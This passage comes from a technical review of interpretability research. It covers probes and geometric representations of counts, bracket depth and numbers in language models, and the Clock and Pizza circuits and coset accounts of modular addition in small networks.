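Gurnee and colleagues still don't know how Haiku combines several earlier lines into one estimate of the line width, or how it handles a next word that spans several tokens.

### The same count in open models

Only Anthropic can inspect Haiku's weights, so other groups have looked for the curve in models anyone can download. The broadest attempt is T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026), which wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters. A linear probe for the count reached an R² of 0.87 in Gemma-2-9B, 0.85 in Qwen3-8B and 0.79 in Llama-3.1-8B, but only 0.36 in GPT-2. The first three principal components explained 94% to 97% of the variance among the centroids in the three newer models and 79% in GPT-2.

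The models with clearer curves were generally better at the task. Gemma-2-9B predicted 78% of line breaks correctly and Qwen3-8B 63%, while the GPT-2 models predicted 12% to 20%. Pythia-410m scored 64% and the much larger GPT-2-XL scored 20%, so size doesn't explain the gap. T-Tech suggests that the training data matter more. These results are correlations, because the group didn't intervene on the curves.

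Two of the comparisons are less informative. In the three newer models, the curve makes one full turn in about 155 characters, which T-Tech notes is close to the line length. PCA often gives one full wave over whatever range the researchers measure, so this may reflect the choice of 150 characters. T-Tech reports that the curve runs clockwise in some models and anticlockwise in others, but the sign of a principal component is arbitrary, and flipping one axis reverses the direction.

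When line width varies, the curve becomes a surface. *Boundary Detection for High-Dimensional Point Clouds* (2026) reproduced the character count in Pythia-2.8B and Llama-3.1-8B with 28 line widths. It treated each averaged activation as a point with two coordinates, position in the line and line width. In Haiku, too, some count features respond more strongly on wide lines or near the end of a line. The centroid for a count of 42 therefore averages over lines that the model represents somewhat differently.

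### Four more ordered quantities

Bassi and Tomar studied two open models from Google, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, and one from Alibaba, Qwen3-4B. Their tasks were:

- bracket depth, the number of brackets still open, from 0 to 10, in sequences that were half synthetic and half real code
- indentation in Python code, from 0 to 5 levels
- position in synthetic tables, with rows from 0 to 14 and columns from 0 to 8
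- the magnitude of numbers in web text, as a power of ten from 0 to 8, so that 500 and 700 both count as 2

For each quantity they trained linear probes on 4,000 tokens and tested them on 1,000. They also computed a centroid h̄_v for every value v and applied PCA to the centroids. They then projected the centroids through each attention head's query matrix,

q̄_v = W_Q h̄_v

and gave the head three scores:

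twist = 1 − corr(‖h̄_u − h̄_v‖, ‖q̄_u − q̄_v‖), over all pairs of values u and v

alignment = the share of variance among the q̄_v that lies along their first principal component

ordinality = |ρ(v, position of q̄_v along that component)|

Here ρ is the Spearman rank correlation. Twist is 0 if the projection preserves the relative distances between values, and grows as the projection rearranges them. Alignment is 1 if the projected centroids lie on a straight line. Ordinality is 1 if their order along the main direction matches the order of the values.

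The table gives the results in the order Gemma-2-2B / Gemma-2-9B / Qwen3-4B.

| Quantity | Best probe score on test data | Components for 90% of centroid variance | Highest twist of any head | Fall in probe score after patching three centroid directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket depth | 0.54 / 0.53 / 0.57 | 1 | 0.03 / 0.06 / 0.13 | 0.34 / 0.26 / 0.42 |
| Table column | 0.98 / 1.00 / 0.99 | 1 | Not reported | 0.74 / 0.83 / 0.65 |
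| Indentation | 0.94 / 0.95 / 0.94 | 2–3 | 0.21 / 0.33 / 0.80 | 0.49 / 0.67 / 0.52 |
| Table row | 0.75 / 0.82 / 0.80 | 3–4 in Gemma, 1 in Qwen | 0.22 / 0.14 / 0.24 | 0.58 / 0.69 / 0.63 |
| Magnitude | 0.54 / 0.55 / 0.69 | 4–5 | 0.21 / 0.29 / 0.72 | 8.2 / 20.0 / 22.2 |

The probe scores are accuracies, except for magnitude, where they are R². R² has no lower limit, and falls of 8 to 22 mean that the patched predictions were much worse than always guessing the mean.

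The most consistent result across the models is that bracket depth and table column each needed only one component, while magnitude needed four or five. Indentation and table rows fell in between. Bassi and Tomar attribute this to how easily the model can get the value from the token itself. They argue that brackets and table columns are "locally computable from token identity", so their centroids are already in place when the text enters the network. For indentation and table rows, attention heads have to combine information from several positions. Magnitude depends on the meaning of the number, and its representation is diffuse. They call this explanation tentative because it rests on four tasks.

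The experiments revealed little shared machinery. Four SAE features in Gemma-2-2B ranked among the top 20 for more than one task, but all four mainly detected the value zero, so they probably mark the beginning of a structure rather than a position within it. Pairs of tasks shared between none and eight of their 20 most strongly twisting heads, and no head made the top 20 for all four tasks. Eight would be well above the two or so shared heads expected by chance in Gemma-2-2B. The absence of a head common to all four tasks is less informative, because bracket depth barely twists in any head and its top 20 may be mostly noise.

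### Straight lines, outliers and the bracket result

Brackets and columns may not replicate the curve that Gurnee and colleagues found in Haiku, although Bassi and Tomar say they do. The character count in Haiku is spread over six components, so by Bassi and Tomar's 90% test for a one-dimensional set, it looks more like indentation or magnitude than like brackets. Gurnee and colleagues also found that table rows and columns in Haiku follow a curve like the seam of a baseball, with ringing, so the column result may not match either.

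In the bracket task, the centroid for depth 0 points in a different direction from the others, and the centroids for depths 2 to 10 are nearly identical by cosine similarity. This resembles the eleven-centroid arrangement in which one outlier accounted for 91% of the variance. But cosine similarity ignores length, so the other depths could still be ordered along a single direction, with deeper nesting further out. Bassi and Tomar could check this by repeating the PCA without depth 0.

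The probes' test accuracy was only 53% to 57%, which suggests that the depths overlap a good deal. Training accuracy was at least 99%, and Bassi and Tomar attribute the gap to shortcuts based on particular bracket characters. Overfitting could also cause it, since a probe with a few thousand weights per depth can fit 4,000 tokens very closely even when the labels are nearly random. Bassi and Tomar compare the test accuracy with a chance level of 9%, or one in eleven, which is correct only if all depths are equally common, and in real code they aren't. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports that probes predicted bracket depth in Python with 82% to 86% accuracy at the input layer of two small models, because most tokens have shallow nesting. Always guessing the most common depth would be a fairer baseline.

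An outlier could also explain the low twist scores, since the long distances to it would dominate the correlation. In the eleven-centroid arrangement, a head could randomly shift the distances among the ten close centroids by about half a unit and still have a twist of only about 0.01. Scores between 0.03 and 0.13 are therefore not enough to establish that heads preserve the arrangement of the depths.

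### Whether a twist score measures twisting

Boundary heads in Haiku rotate the count so that it lines up with the width. A rotation preserves the distances between values, so a head that did nothing else would have a twist score of zero. The score also uses only the query matrix and one variable, whereas twisting in Haiku relates two variables, one in the query and one in the key. A high score may mean that a head discards part of the representation, and a head that performs the operation Gurnee and colleagues describe could still have a low score.

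The models differed most in this score. For indentation, Qwen's most twisting head scored 0.80, against 0.21 and 0.33 in the Gemma models. Bassi and Tomar describe Qwen's twist as 4 to 10 times as strong for indentation and magnitude, but the ratios in their results run from about 2.4 to 3.8. They suggest that rotary position encoding, which builds token order into attention, may be responsible. The Gemma-2 models use it too, so it can't explain the difference by itself.

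Qwen's twisting heads for indentation had ordinality scores of at least 0.77, while its twisting heads for magnitude scored at most 0.23. Bassi and Tomar interpret this as the indentation heads reorganising the values coherently and the magnitude heads scrambling them. With only six indentation levels, a random order scores at least 0.77 about one time in ten. Several heads reached that score, which is stronger evidence than one head would be, but the heads aren't independent because they take the same centroids as input.

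Qwen's results may contain another outlier. Bassi and Tomar report that the first component's share of the variance for indentation and table rows jumps to nearly 100% in Qwen's middle layers. For magnitude it reaches 95% at some layer, which conflicts with their statement that magnitude needs four or five components in every model. A few tokens with enormous activations, often at the start of a text, could cause such jumps across unrelated tasks. If those tokens belong mostly to one value, such as indentation level 0, that value's centroid would move far from the rest. This might also raise the twist, if the query matrix shrinks the outlier's direction. This explanation is only a guess, but repeating the analysis without the first token of each text would test it.

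The evidence for tiling is also narrower than the paper's summary suggests. Bassi and Tomar list place-cell tiling for brackets and table columns "across all models", but they had no SAE for Qwen, and their feature counts for the Gemma models leave out table columns. For brackets in Gemma-2-2B, 15 of the top 20 features at one layer were selective, meaning their peak was more than three times their average. A feature that responds only to depth 0 easily passes this test, so the count doesn't show that features cover the intermediate depths.

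For magnitude, up to 12 of the top 20 features were selective, but none rose or fell steadily with the number's size. Bassi and Tomar treat this as a sign of disorder, but a feature that peaks partway along the range doesn't rise or fall steadily either, and most of Haiku's count features peak this way. The erratic responses they describe are better evidence of disorder. Even so, the choice of labels may have hidden some order. If a model arranges numbers partly by their last digit, averaging everything from 100 to 999 would blur the pattern. Gemma and Qwen also process numbers one digit at a time, so the first digit of 4,182 isn't enough to determine how large the number will be.

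### Whether bracket depth is local to the token

A more basic problem with the token-identity explanation is that bracket depth depends on earlier tokens. In the sequence ([{}]), the depths after each token are 1, 2, 3, 2, 1 and 0. The same opening bracket can be at depth 1 in one place and depth 7 in another. The vertical bar that separates cells in a Markdown table also looks the same in every column, so finding the column means counting the bars since the start of the row. Both tasks require a running total, as the character count does.

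At the embedding layer of these models, every copy of a token has the same vector, so the centroids for two depths can differ there only if the depths contain different mixtures of tokens. If researchers count depth after each token, for instance, an opening bracket can never have depth 0. Tokens that contain several brackets can reveal more about depth than a single bracket would. *Failure by Interference* (2025) notes that the tokenizers of the models it studied combine up to four closing parentheses into one token. A token of four can appear in balanced code only where at least four brackets were open. These differences could separate depth 0 from the rest without distinguishing depth 3 from depth 7, which would fit the bracket results well.

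A circuit in another model shows how attention can supply the missing information. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) examined a network trained with most of its weights at zero, on the task of closing Python lists with one bracket or two. One attention head averages a signal from the opening brackets over the whole context and writes the result to the residual stream as a single number. Another head uses that number to determine whether to close a nested list. Because the average covers the whole context, a misleading code comment could make the network close a flat list with two brackets. Such comments caused the same error in ordinary networks of similar ability, so those networks may depend on the context in a similar way.

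Bassi and Tomar's results also suggest that the network does some computation on brackets. The first component's share of the variance in the bracket centroids starts at 0.65 to 0.78, too low to pass the 90% test, and rises to at least 0.98. For table rows in Gemma-2-9B the share rises from 0.62 to 0.87, which they interpret as attention heads building the representation. The best probes for table columns came from layers 12, 24 and 16 in the three models, all near the middle of the network. If the token alone were enough to identify the column, a probe on an early layer should do almost as well.

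A better test would hold the token fixed, for example by comparing only opening parentheses at different depths or only vertical bars in different columns. If the order disappeared, the original pattern came from the mixture of tokens. If the order survived in later layers, it must have come from attention, and the difference between brackets and indentation would need another explanation.

### From a readable quantity to the model's output

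Patching the three centroid directions sharply lowered probe scores, while patching three random directions had almost no effect in nearly every case. Bassi and Tomar report that the centroid drop was always more than 28 times the random drop, but for magnitude in Qwen the drops were 22.2 and 3.10, a ratio of about 7.

Random directions are a weak control. In a space of more than 2,000 dimensions, three random directions account for roughly a thousandth of the variation between tokens, so patching them changes very little. A stronger control would use three directions along which the activations vary a lot for unrelated reasons.

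Bassi and Tomar conclude that the centroid directions are necessary for a linear probe to read the quantity. To show this, they would need to train a new probe on the patched activations, because the same information might also lie in directions that the old probe ignored. The full title of *Refit the Probe* similarly states that ablating a single direction does not test necessity.

Even a new probe would not show that the model uses the quantity, a limit that Bassi and Tomar acknowledge. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, show that a probe can read bracket depth even when the model does not use it. They trained two-layer transformers, with one attention head per layer, to close brackets in the right order. On the harder versions of the task, a probe could read the depth fairly well, with a correlation of 0.67 between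 predicted and true values, but removing the depth directions did not reduce accuracy. When the researchers instead stopped the second layer's head from attending to the matching opening bracket, accuracy on distant pairs fell by 97 percentage points, compared with 1 point for blocking a random connection.

These networks are tiny, and their task requires finding one matching token, which may favour attention over a stored depth. Sharma and colleagues also found signs that the depth and distance directions help attention find the right bracket. The experiment shows only that depth can be readable from a network that doesn't need it, so the Gemma and Qwen results don't establish whether those models use the quantities that can be read from them.

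Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison of four tasks with the models' output as the measure, but there is new evidence on counting. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct keeps to a target length, such as a sentence of exactly ten words. They identified three attention heads whose combined output grows as the end approaches. The heads' keys lie on a curve ordered by target length, and their queries lie on a curve ordered by current position. In two of the heads, the query for each position aligns best with the key for the same target length, and in the third the match is slightly offset. The similarities between positions and lengths also show ringing, as they do in Haiku.

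Dunefsky and colleagues gave the model two random strings of equal length, followed by a third, and recorded where it predicted the third would end. They then replaced the activations at the closing marks of the first two strings with activations from a prompt with shorter strings. The model now predicted that the third string would end at about the shorter length. Because the patch replaced the whole activation at those tokens, the result shows where the model stores the length but not that the curve carries it. They call the geometry identical to Haiku's because the plots and similarity patterns look similar in both models, but they didn't compute a score that compares the two directly.

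In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tried to improve line-breaking in Llama-3.1-8B by training only the geometry. They fine-tuned a small set of added weights to move the count's centroids towards an ideal helix, without rewarding correct line breaks. The geometry improved, and the average error fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3. Ordinary training on the output reduced the error to 4.6.

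The shape may not have caused the whole improvement. In a parallel experiment on questions such as which month comes four months after June, geometric training raised accuracy from 36.3% to 73.3%. When Todd and colleagues copied only the improved coordinates into the original model, its accuracy was 37.3%. Almost all of the gain on that task depended on changes outside the geometry they had trained.

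## One task in many architectures: modular addition and recurrent networks

Nobody has a complete account of how a language model tracks brackets or table rows, so researchers who find similar curves in two models can't check whether the models compute in the same way. Small networks that add whole numbers modulo a fixed number are a better test case because the task has a simple mathematical solution, researchers can run every possible input, and they can train hundreds of networks with different designs.

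### Adding numbers as angles

Modular addition works like a clock, where three hours after 11 o'clock is 2 o'clock because the count starts again at 12. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studies a one-layer transformer trained to add numbers from 0 to 112 modulo 113. The training data contained 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. The network soon answered all of those correctly but did poorly on the rest. Then, after about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the remaining sums rose to nearly 100%. Power and colleagues had reported this kind of delayed generalisation in 2022 and named it grokking.

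The trained network treats each number as an angle. At frequency k, it places the number t on a circle at

(cos(w_k t), sin(w_k t)), where w_k = 2πk/113

so k sets how far around the circle each step from t to t + 1 goes. To add two numbers, the network adds their angles. If α = w_k a and β = w_k b are the two angles, the formulas are

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β

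It then gives every possible answer c a score, which is a weighted sum over several frequencies of

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

Each of these cosines is exactly 1 for the correct answer and less than 1 for every other answer.

The sum 55 + 71 is 126, which is 13 modulo 113. At frequency k = 1, the correct answer scores 1, but the wrong answer 14 scores 0.998, so a tiny error in the activations could make 14 score higher. At k = 40, consecutive numbers are far apart on the circle, and 14 scores −0.61. The wrong answers 61 and 78 both score 0.998 at k = 40, but they score −0.89 at k = 1. Each frequency therefore gives low scores to wrong answers that score almost 1 at the other. Two frequencies still leave little room for error, because 10 and 16 score 1.91 out of a possible 2 when summed over both.

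Nanda and colleagues found that their network relied on five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If the cosines at these frequencies are weighted equally, they sum to 5 for the correct answer and about 2.6 for the best wrong answer. A weighted sum of the five cosines explained 95% of the variance in the network's actual scores.

Ablations confirmed that the network depended on these five frequencies. Removing any one from the output substantially raised the network's loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce. Keeping only these five lowered the loss by 70%, so the rest of the output was slightly harmful. The researchers also found ten directions in the MLP activations, a cosine and a sine for each frequency, that carry the sum to the output. Removing them made the network do worse than random guessing.

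### What happens during grokking

The same two kinds of removal helped explain the delay. Nanda and colleagues measured the loss at earlier stages of training, once with only the five frequencies kept (restricted loss) and once with only those five removed (excluded loss). They computed excluded loss on the training sums to see how well the network could do on them by memory alone. They used the two measures to divide training into three phases.

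| Phase | Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Loss on unseen sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | Falls | Stays high | Stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Rises | Starts to fall | Stays high |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Levels off | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly |

During circuit formation, the network gradually comes to rely on the five frequencies, even for sums it had memorised, but its accuracy doesn't change. This shift leads to a jump in accuracy on unseen sums only later, during cleanup, when the network discards the memorised answers.

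Weight decay, which pushes the weights towards zero during training, seems to drive this change. The circuit solves the task with smaller weights than the memorised answers need. Without weight decay or some similar pressure, Nanda and colleagues' networks did not grok. According to Barez and colleagues, Varma and colleagues (2023) explained grokking as a competition between the memorised and general solutions. They correctly predicted from this that a network that had grokked could lose the general solution ("ungrokking"), and that some networks would generalise only partly.

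Researchers can't compute restricted or excluded loss until they know which frequencies the finished network uses, so they can use these measures to explain a jump afterwards but not, in their current form, to predict one.

### Clock and Pizza

The angle formulas contain products such as cos(w_k a) cos(w_k b), so the network has to multiply. Attention can do this because it multiplies a weight that depends on one token by a value from another. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) investigated what happens when attention can't multiply. They trained two one-layer transformers to add modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one with attention weights fixed so that every position counted equally. In the second, attention could only add the two numbers' vectors together.

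Both networks arranged the numbers in near-perfect circles, scoring about 99.8% on a measure of how closely the embeddings follow cosine waves. But Zhong and colleagues concluded that the networks used different algorithms. The network with ordinary attention added angles, as Nanda and colleagues had described. Zhong and colleagues call this method the Clock and the other network's method the Pizza.

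The Pizza algorithm uses the midpoint between two numbers on a circle. On a 12-hour dial, 1 + 3, 12 + 4 and 10 + 6 all come to 4. The midpoint of 1 and 3 is near the rim, towards 2 o'clock. The midpoint of 12 and 4 is halfway out in the same direction, and the midpoint of 10 and 6 is halfway out towards 8 o'clock. All three lie on the line through 2 and 8. Each total has its own line through the centre, so the network can find the total from the line nearest to the midpoint. The regions nearest to each line look like slices of pizza.

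In symbols, the midpoint is

cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The second part gives the line, and the first gives the distance from the centre. The network then needs to ignore which side of the centre the midpoint is on. It can do this with absolute values, which an MLP layer computes easily, and has no need to multiply its inputs. The two algorithms give answer c these scores:

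Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is a weakness when the two numbers are opposite each other on the dial. For example, 11 + 5 also comes to 4, but the midpoint of 11 and 5 is at the centre, where all the lines meet, so it doesn't single out 4. The network compensates by using several circles with different frequencies, since numbers that are opposite on one circle usually aren't opposite on another.

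### Telling the two apart

Both algorithms start from circular embeddings, so Zhong and colleagues couldn't tell them apart by looking at the embeddings. They had to test how the output depended on the inputs.

If a network uses the Pizza algorithm, its score for the correct answer should depend on the gap between the two inputs, a and b. *The Clock and the Pizza* measures this by dividing the variation in the score among sums with the same gap by the variation among all sums. A low ratio, which the paper calls distance irrelevance, means that the gap explains most of the variation. The ratio was 0.17 for the network with fixed attention and 0.85 for the one with ordinary attention.

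A second measure compares how a network responds to a small change in each of its two inputs. A network that only adds its inputs should respond the same way to a change in either, whereas one that multiplies them generally won't. On a scale where 100% means identical responses, the fixed-attention network scored 99% and the other scored 33%.

Zhong and colleagues also deleted all but one circle from the embeddings. The fixed-attention network then got 32.8% of sums right, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular gaps between a and b, as expected for the Pizza algorithm. With three circles, it reached 91.4%, while the ordinary network reached 100%. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the fixed-attention network's scores from a single circle, while the Clock formula explained about 75%. A researcher who had tried only the Clock formula might have accepted 75% as a reasonable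 fit and missed the Pizza algorithm.

To see how architecture affects which algorithm a network learns, the researchers trained networks with attention ranging from fixed to ordinary. Weak attention mostly led to the Pizza and strong attention to the Clock, with a fairly sharp transition between them. In wider networks, the transition came at stronger attention. Some networks seemed to use the Clock on some circles and the Pizza on others.

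Many networks had no clear circles. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that learned the task passed the researchers' test for circular embeddings, and between 6% and 12% of deeper ones did. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a looping three-dimensional curve. Part of this variety may come from the measurement, though. The test checks principal components one by one, and PCA can blend two circles of nearly the same size into components that match neither, so a network built entirely from circles could fail the test.

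### Whether Clock and Pizza are one algorithm

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* that both designs learn the same algorithm. They grouped the neurons in the first MLP layer by frequency and studied each group's activations as a cloud of points, with one point for each of the 3,481 possible addition problems. For the activations, they used each neuron's total input before the step that sets negative values to zero.

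Their argument relies on a finding from an overlapping team. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, found that the input to a first-layer neuron is usually close to

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ)

where φ and ψ are phases that the neuron learns for the two numbers. If the phases are equal, this becomes

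(cos wa + cos wb) cos φ − (sin wa + sin wb) sin φ

Every neuron in the group then mixes the same two bracketed quantities, which are twice the coordinates of the Pizza's midpoint, so the cloud of points is a flat disc. If the phases are unrelated, the neurons mix four quantities, and the cloud is a torus, the surface of a doughnut. The Clock's pattern, a circle on which only a + b determines the position, can't occur under either condition.

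So the shape depends on whether the phases match. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues checked whether they do in Zhong and colleagues' two transformer designs and in two networks without attention, one that adds the embeddings and one that concatenates them. They trained 703 networks in total according to their main text, but 703 of each design according to their appendix. For every neuron, they recorded the pair (a, b) that activated it most, after rescaling for frequency. When the phases match, this pair has a = b.

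In both transformers, most neurons were at or near a = b. The researchers compared designs using a statistic that is zero when two distributions are identical. This statistic was between 0.02 and 0.03 for the two transformers, and between 0.17 and 0.21 for either transformer and the side-by-side network. The small difference between the transformers was still statistically significant.

They also downloaded a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. They examined one frequency group in each network, and two principal components explained more than 99% of its variance. The Clock network's points formed the same disc as the Pizza network's. This is their most persuasive result, because it comes from one of the original networks and contradicts the pure version of the Clock.

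For networks with up to three layers, they computed Betti numbers, which count the pieces and holes in a shape. Both transformer designs mostly had discs in the first layer and discs or circles in later layers. They say the output discs they checked were really circles with holes too small for the method to detect. The first-layer discs are more likely to be real discs, since the formula for matching phases predicts a filled disc.

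The evidence supports a shared shape in the first layer better than it supports a shared algorithm. The transformers differed by 0.78 on Zhong and colleagues' measure of whether the two inputs have the same effect, and by 0.21 on distance irrelevance. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues describe the transformers as close on both measures, but in their table they label the 0.78 difference "very strong". They also report that, with ordinary attention, some neurons contain an extra term that depends on a + b, which they take as a sign that attention acts as a weak non-linear step. A reasonable reading is that the ordinary transformers mostly use the Pizza algorithm with a little of the Clock, similar to the hybrids Zhong and colleagues had suggested.

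Two networks can form identical discs and still compute their outputs from them differently. Zhong and colleagues' tests measured the output. None of the new comparisons swaps activations between designs to check whether the later steps match.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues apply a looser standard to the side-by-side network, whose first layer forms a torus. A torus has different Betti numbers from a disc, but they still count the network as the same class of solution because the disc is a linear projection of the torus, meaning that a network can get the disc from the torus by taking weighted sums of coordinates. But another linear projection of the same torus keeps only cos wa and sin wa, leaving a circle that has no information about b and would be useless for addition. We can therefore infer little about what a network can compute from its membership in this class.

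The study covers only addition modulo 59, and its analysis of phases covers only networks with one hidden layer. Its networks were trained on 90% of the sums, compared with 30% in Nanda and colleagues' experiment, and the two transformer designs were trained with different amounts of weight decay. Zhong and colleagues don't seem to have published a reply.

### Other group operations

Adding modulo 113 is the same as combining rotations of a 113-sided polygon. Mathematicians call any set of operations that can be combined and undone in this way a group. Another group is S5, the 120 ways to shuffle five cards. The task for S5 is to find the single shuffle that has the same effect as two shuffles in a row.

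Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed one algorithm for every finite group. Group theorists can represent each operation a by a matrix ρ(a), chosen so that multiplying matrices matches combining operations:

ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab)

They call such a set of matrices a representation, a narrower sense of the word than in neural networks. In the proposed algorithm, the network looks up the matrices for a and b, multiplies them, and scores each answer c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), where c⁻¹ is the inverse of c. The trace is largest when c is correct. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2cos(w_k(a + b − c)), so Nanda and colleagues' algorithm is a special case.

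A group has several basic representations, just as modular addition has several frequencies, and a network can use any workable combination. The simplest one for S5 assigns 1 to shuffles made of an even number of swaps and −1 to the rest. This representation can only narrow the answer to 60 candidates, so the network needs at least one other representation.

Chughtai and colleagues trained MLPs and transformers on seven groups and reported that all of them used this algorithm. But 50 networks trained on S5, differing only in their random starting weights, didn't all learn the same representations. Most learned two, and some learned more. Transformers consistently learned fewer than MLPs, and networks didn't reliably learn the simplest representations. Chughtai and colleagues took this as support for "weak universality", in which networks share a general method, and as evidence against "strong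 universality", in which they share the same features and circuits.

Later work disputed the general method too. Stander and colleagues trained networks on the same shuffling tasks in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023). According to McCracken and colleagues, Stander's team found circuits that used cosets instead of multiplying matrices. A coset is a subset of operations with something in common, such as all the shuffles that put the ace on top. A network can combine several such facts about a shuffle until only one possible shuffle remains. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) then described another mechanism, the "ρ-set circuit", and used compact proofs to test that explanation.

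Chughtai and colleagues showed that their main S5 network needed the product ρ(ab), but not that it multiplied two matrices to get it. The entries of ρ(ab) were present in the MLP neurons, and removing the larger of the two sets raised the loss from almost zero to 7.55, which is worse than random guessing.

### How abstract a shared algorithm can be

McCracken and colleagues propose that cosets provide the common method after all, including for modular addition. They model this method on the Chinese Remainder Theorem. Suppose the answer to a sum modulo 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. Only 10 fits both conditions among the numbers from 0 to 90, so the sum can be solved through two easier ones, modulo 7 and modulo 13.

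This doesn't work directly for a prime modulus such as 113, which has no smaller factors to divide by. McCracken and colleagues therefore use "approximate cosets", sets of numbers that lie close together on the circle for a given frequency. For 55 + 71, which equals 13 modulo 113, the frequency k = 1 puts 13 next to 12 and 14, while k = 40 puts it next to 61 and 78. Only 13 is in both sets. They proved that the number of frequencies needed to separate the correct answer from the others grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and the counts in trained networks followed this pattern.

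They compare their algorithm to a general recipe that programmers can implement in different ways, and treat Clock and Pizza as two implementations of it. Their follow-up, with Moisescu-Pareja as first author, makes the stronger claim that the two implementations also share the same geometry, though either claim could be true without the other.

A description this abstract makes it easier for networks to count as the same. At the extreme, every network that adds correctly is the same at Marr's computational level, including one that has memorised the table of sums. The approximate-coset account excludes that network, and also any network with only one frequency, which would have no sets to intersect. McCracken and colleagues say that single-frequency networks occur, though rarely and only with unusual training settings.

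Their account also leaves large differences unexplained. One-layer MLPs without learned embeddings use every available frequency (29 for addition modulo 59). Adding a learned embedding or another layer reduces this to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues don't know why. They also haven't tested groups with more structure than modular addition, which has very little, but less than shuffling, which has the most. They conjecture that coset circuits are universal.

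Two tasks can also have solutions of the same shape because the tasks are mathematically the same. *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026) predicts circles for multiplication modulo a prime as well as for addition. Modulo 7, for example, the powers of 3 cycle through 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. If a network places the numbers around a circle in that order, it can multiply by adding angles. A topological test, which ignores labels, would find the same loop in both tasks, but a test that compared each number's position across the tasks would find different arrangements.

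### Recurrent networks

In the networks above, similar geometry left room for different algorithms. Recurrent networks provide an example of the reverse. A recurrent network reads its input one step at a time and keeps a running state, which it updates by a fixed rule:

h_{t+1} = F(h_t, x_t)

where h_t is the state and x_t the input at step t. Researchers can describe such a network by its fixed points, the states that the rule leaves unchanged when the input is constant. For example, a network that has to remember whether a switch is on or off could use two stable fixed points, one for each position.

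*Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (Maheswaranathan et al., 2019) compared many networks on three tasks, including producing a sine wave and adding up a signal over time. The geometry of the networks' states varied significantly with the architecture and with the activation function, the non-linear step in the update rule, but the arrangement of the fixed points varied far less. The networks' solutions also looked similar when the researchers approximated the update rule near the fixed points with a linear one. For the sine wave, these solutions were essentially simple oscillations.

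The mathematics explains how this is possible. Near a fixed point h*, the update is approximately

h_{t+1} − h* ≈ J(h_t − h*)

where J is a matrix. The eigenvalues of J determine whether a small disturbance fades, persists or oscillates. If another network's states are those of the first after stretching by an invertible matrix A, its matrix is AJA⁻¹, which has the same eigenvalues, so an oscillation takes the same number of steps in both.

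The architectures still differed in how many dimensions their networks used to add up a signal, and in how much the effects that a linear approximation leaves out contributed. The method could compare only networks with the same number of fixed points, but the vast majority met this condition.

Whether networks count as having the same solution therefore depends on the grade of sameness that researchers choose. These recurrent networks' solutions differed in the shape of their states but were much the same when compared by their fixed points. Zhong and colleagues' two transformers had the same circles in their embeddings but responded differently to changes in their inputs. The networks that Chughtai and colleagues trained on S5 didn't all use the same representations, so a comparison of features could show differences even if the networks shared a general method. In each case, the researchers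 needed a second kind of measurement to find what the first had missed.

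## Same shape, same subspace or same machinery across tasks

A language model uses the number 3 to count apples, to say what comes after 2 and to add. It might arrange the numbers in the same shape for each task but along different directions. It might put the shape in the same subspace, so that erasing it for one task erases it for the others. Or it might use the same attention heads and MLPs to process the number each time. Bassi and Tomar looked for shared machinery by counting the twisting heads that pairs of tasks had in common.

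### The numbers 1 to 9 in different sentences

Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *The Representational Geometry of Number*, distinguished the shape of number representations from the subspace they occupy. They wrote five sentences for each task, covering quantity ("I have a total of 3 apples"), order, comparison, addition, multiplication, and whether a number is odd or prime. The numbers appeared as digits or as words. They recorded the activation at the number, three-quarters of the way through BERT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5-7B and a version of Qwen2.5 with extra mathematical training.

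The shape changed little between tasks. After the best rotation and rescaling, the average mismatch between two tasks was 0.010, where 0 is a perfect match. Shuffling the numbers raised the mismatch to between 0.077 and 0.273. This comparison matters more than the small score, because nine points that were all equally far apart would match perfectly in any order.

The arrangement also resembled the mental number line that psychologists infer from how quickly people compare numbers. Activations became less similar as the distance or the ratio between two numbers grew. The match was incomplete because, in the mathematical model, small numbers were easier to tell apart than large ones in sentences about "greater than" and "the number after", but not in those about "smaller than" and "the number before".

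To compare subspaces in that model, the researchers took the main components of task A and measured how much of task B's variance they captured:

overlap = variance of B along A's components / total variance of B

The result was usually below 0.2, though it reached 0.36 to 0.42 for the number before and the number after. But when they searched for pairs of directions, one in each task, along which the activations correlated most, the average correlation was typically 0.80 to 0.90, though lower for the odd and prime tasks. They concluded that numbers occupy distinct subspaces in different tasks, and that linear maps can largely convert these subspaces into one another.

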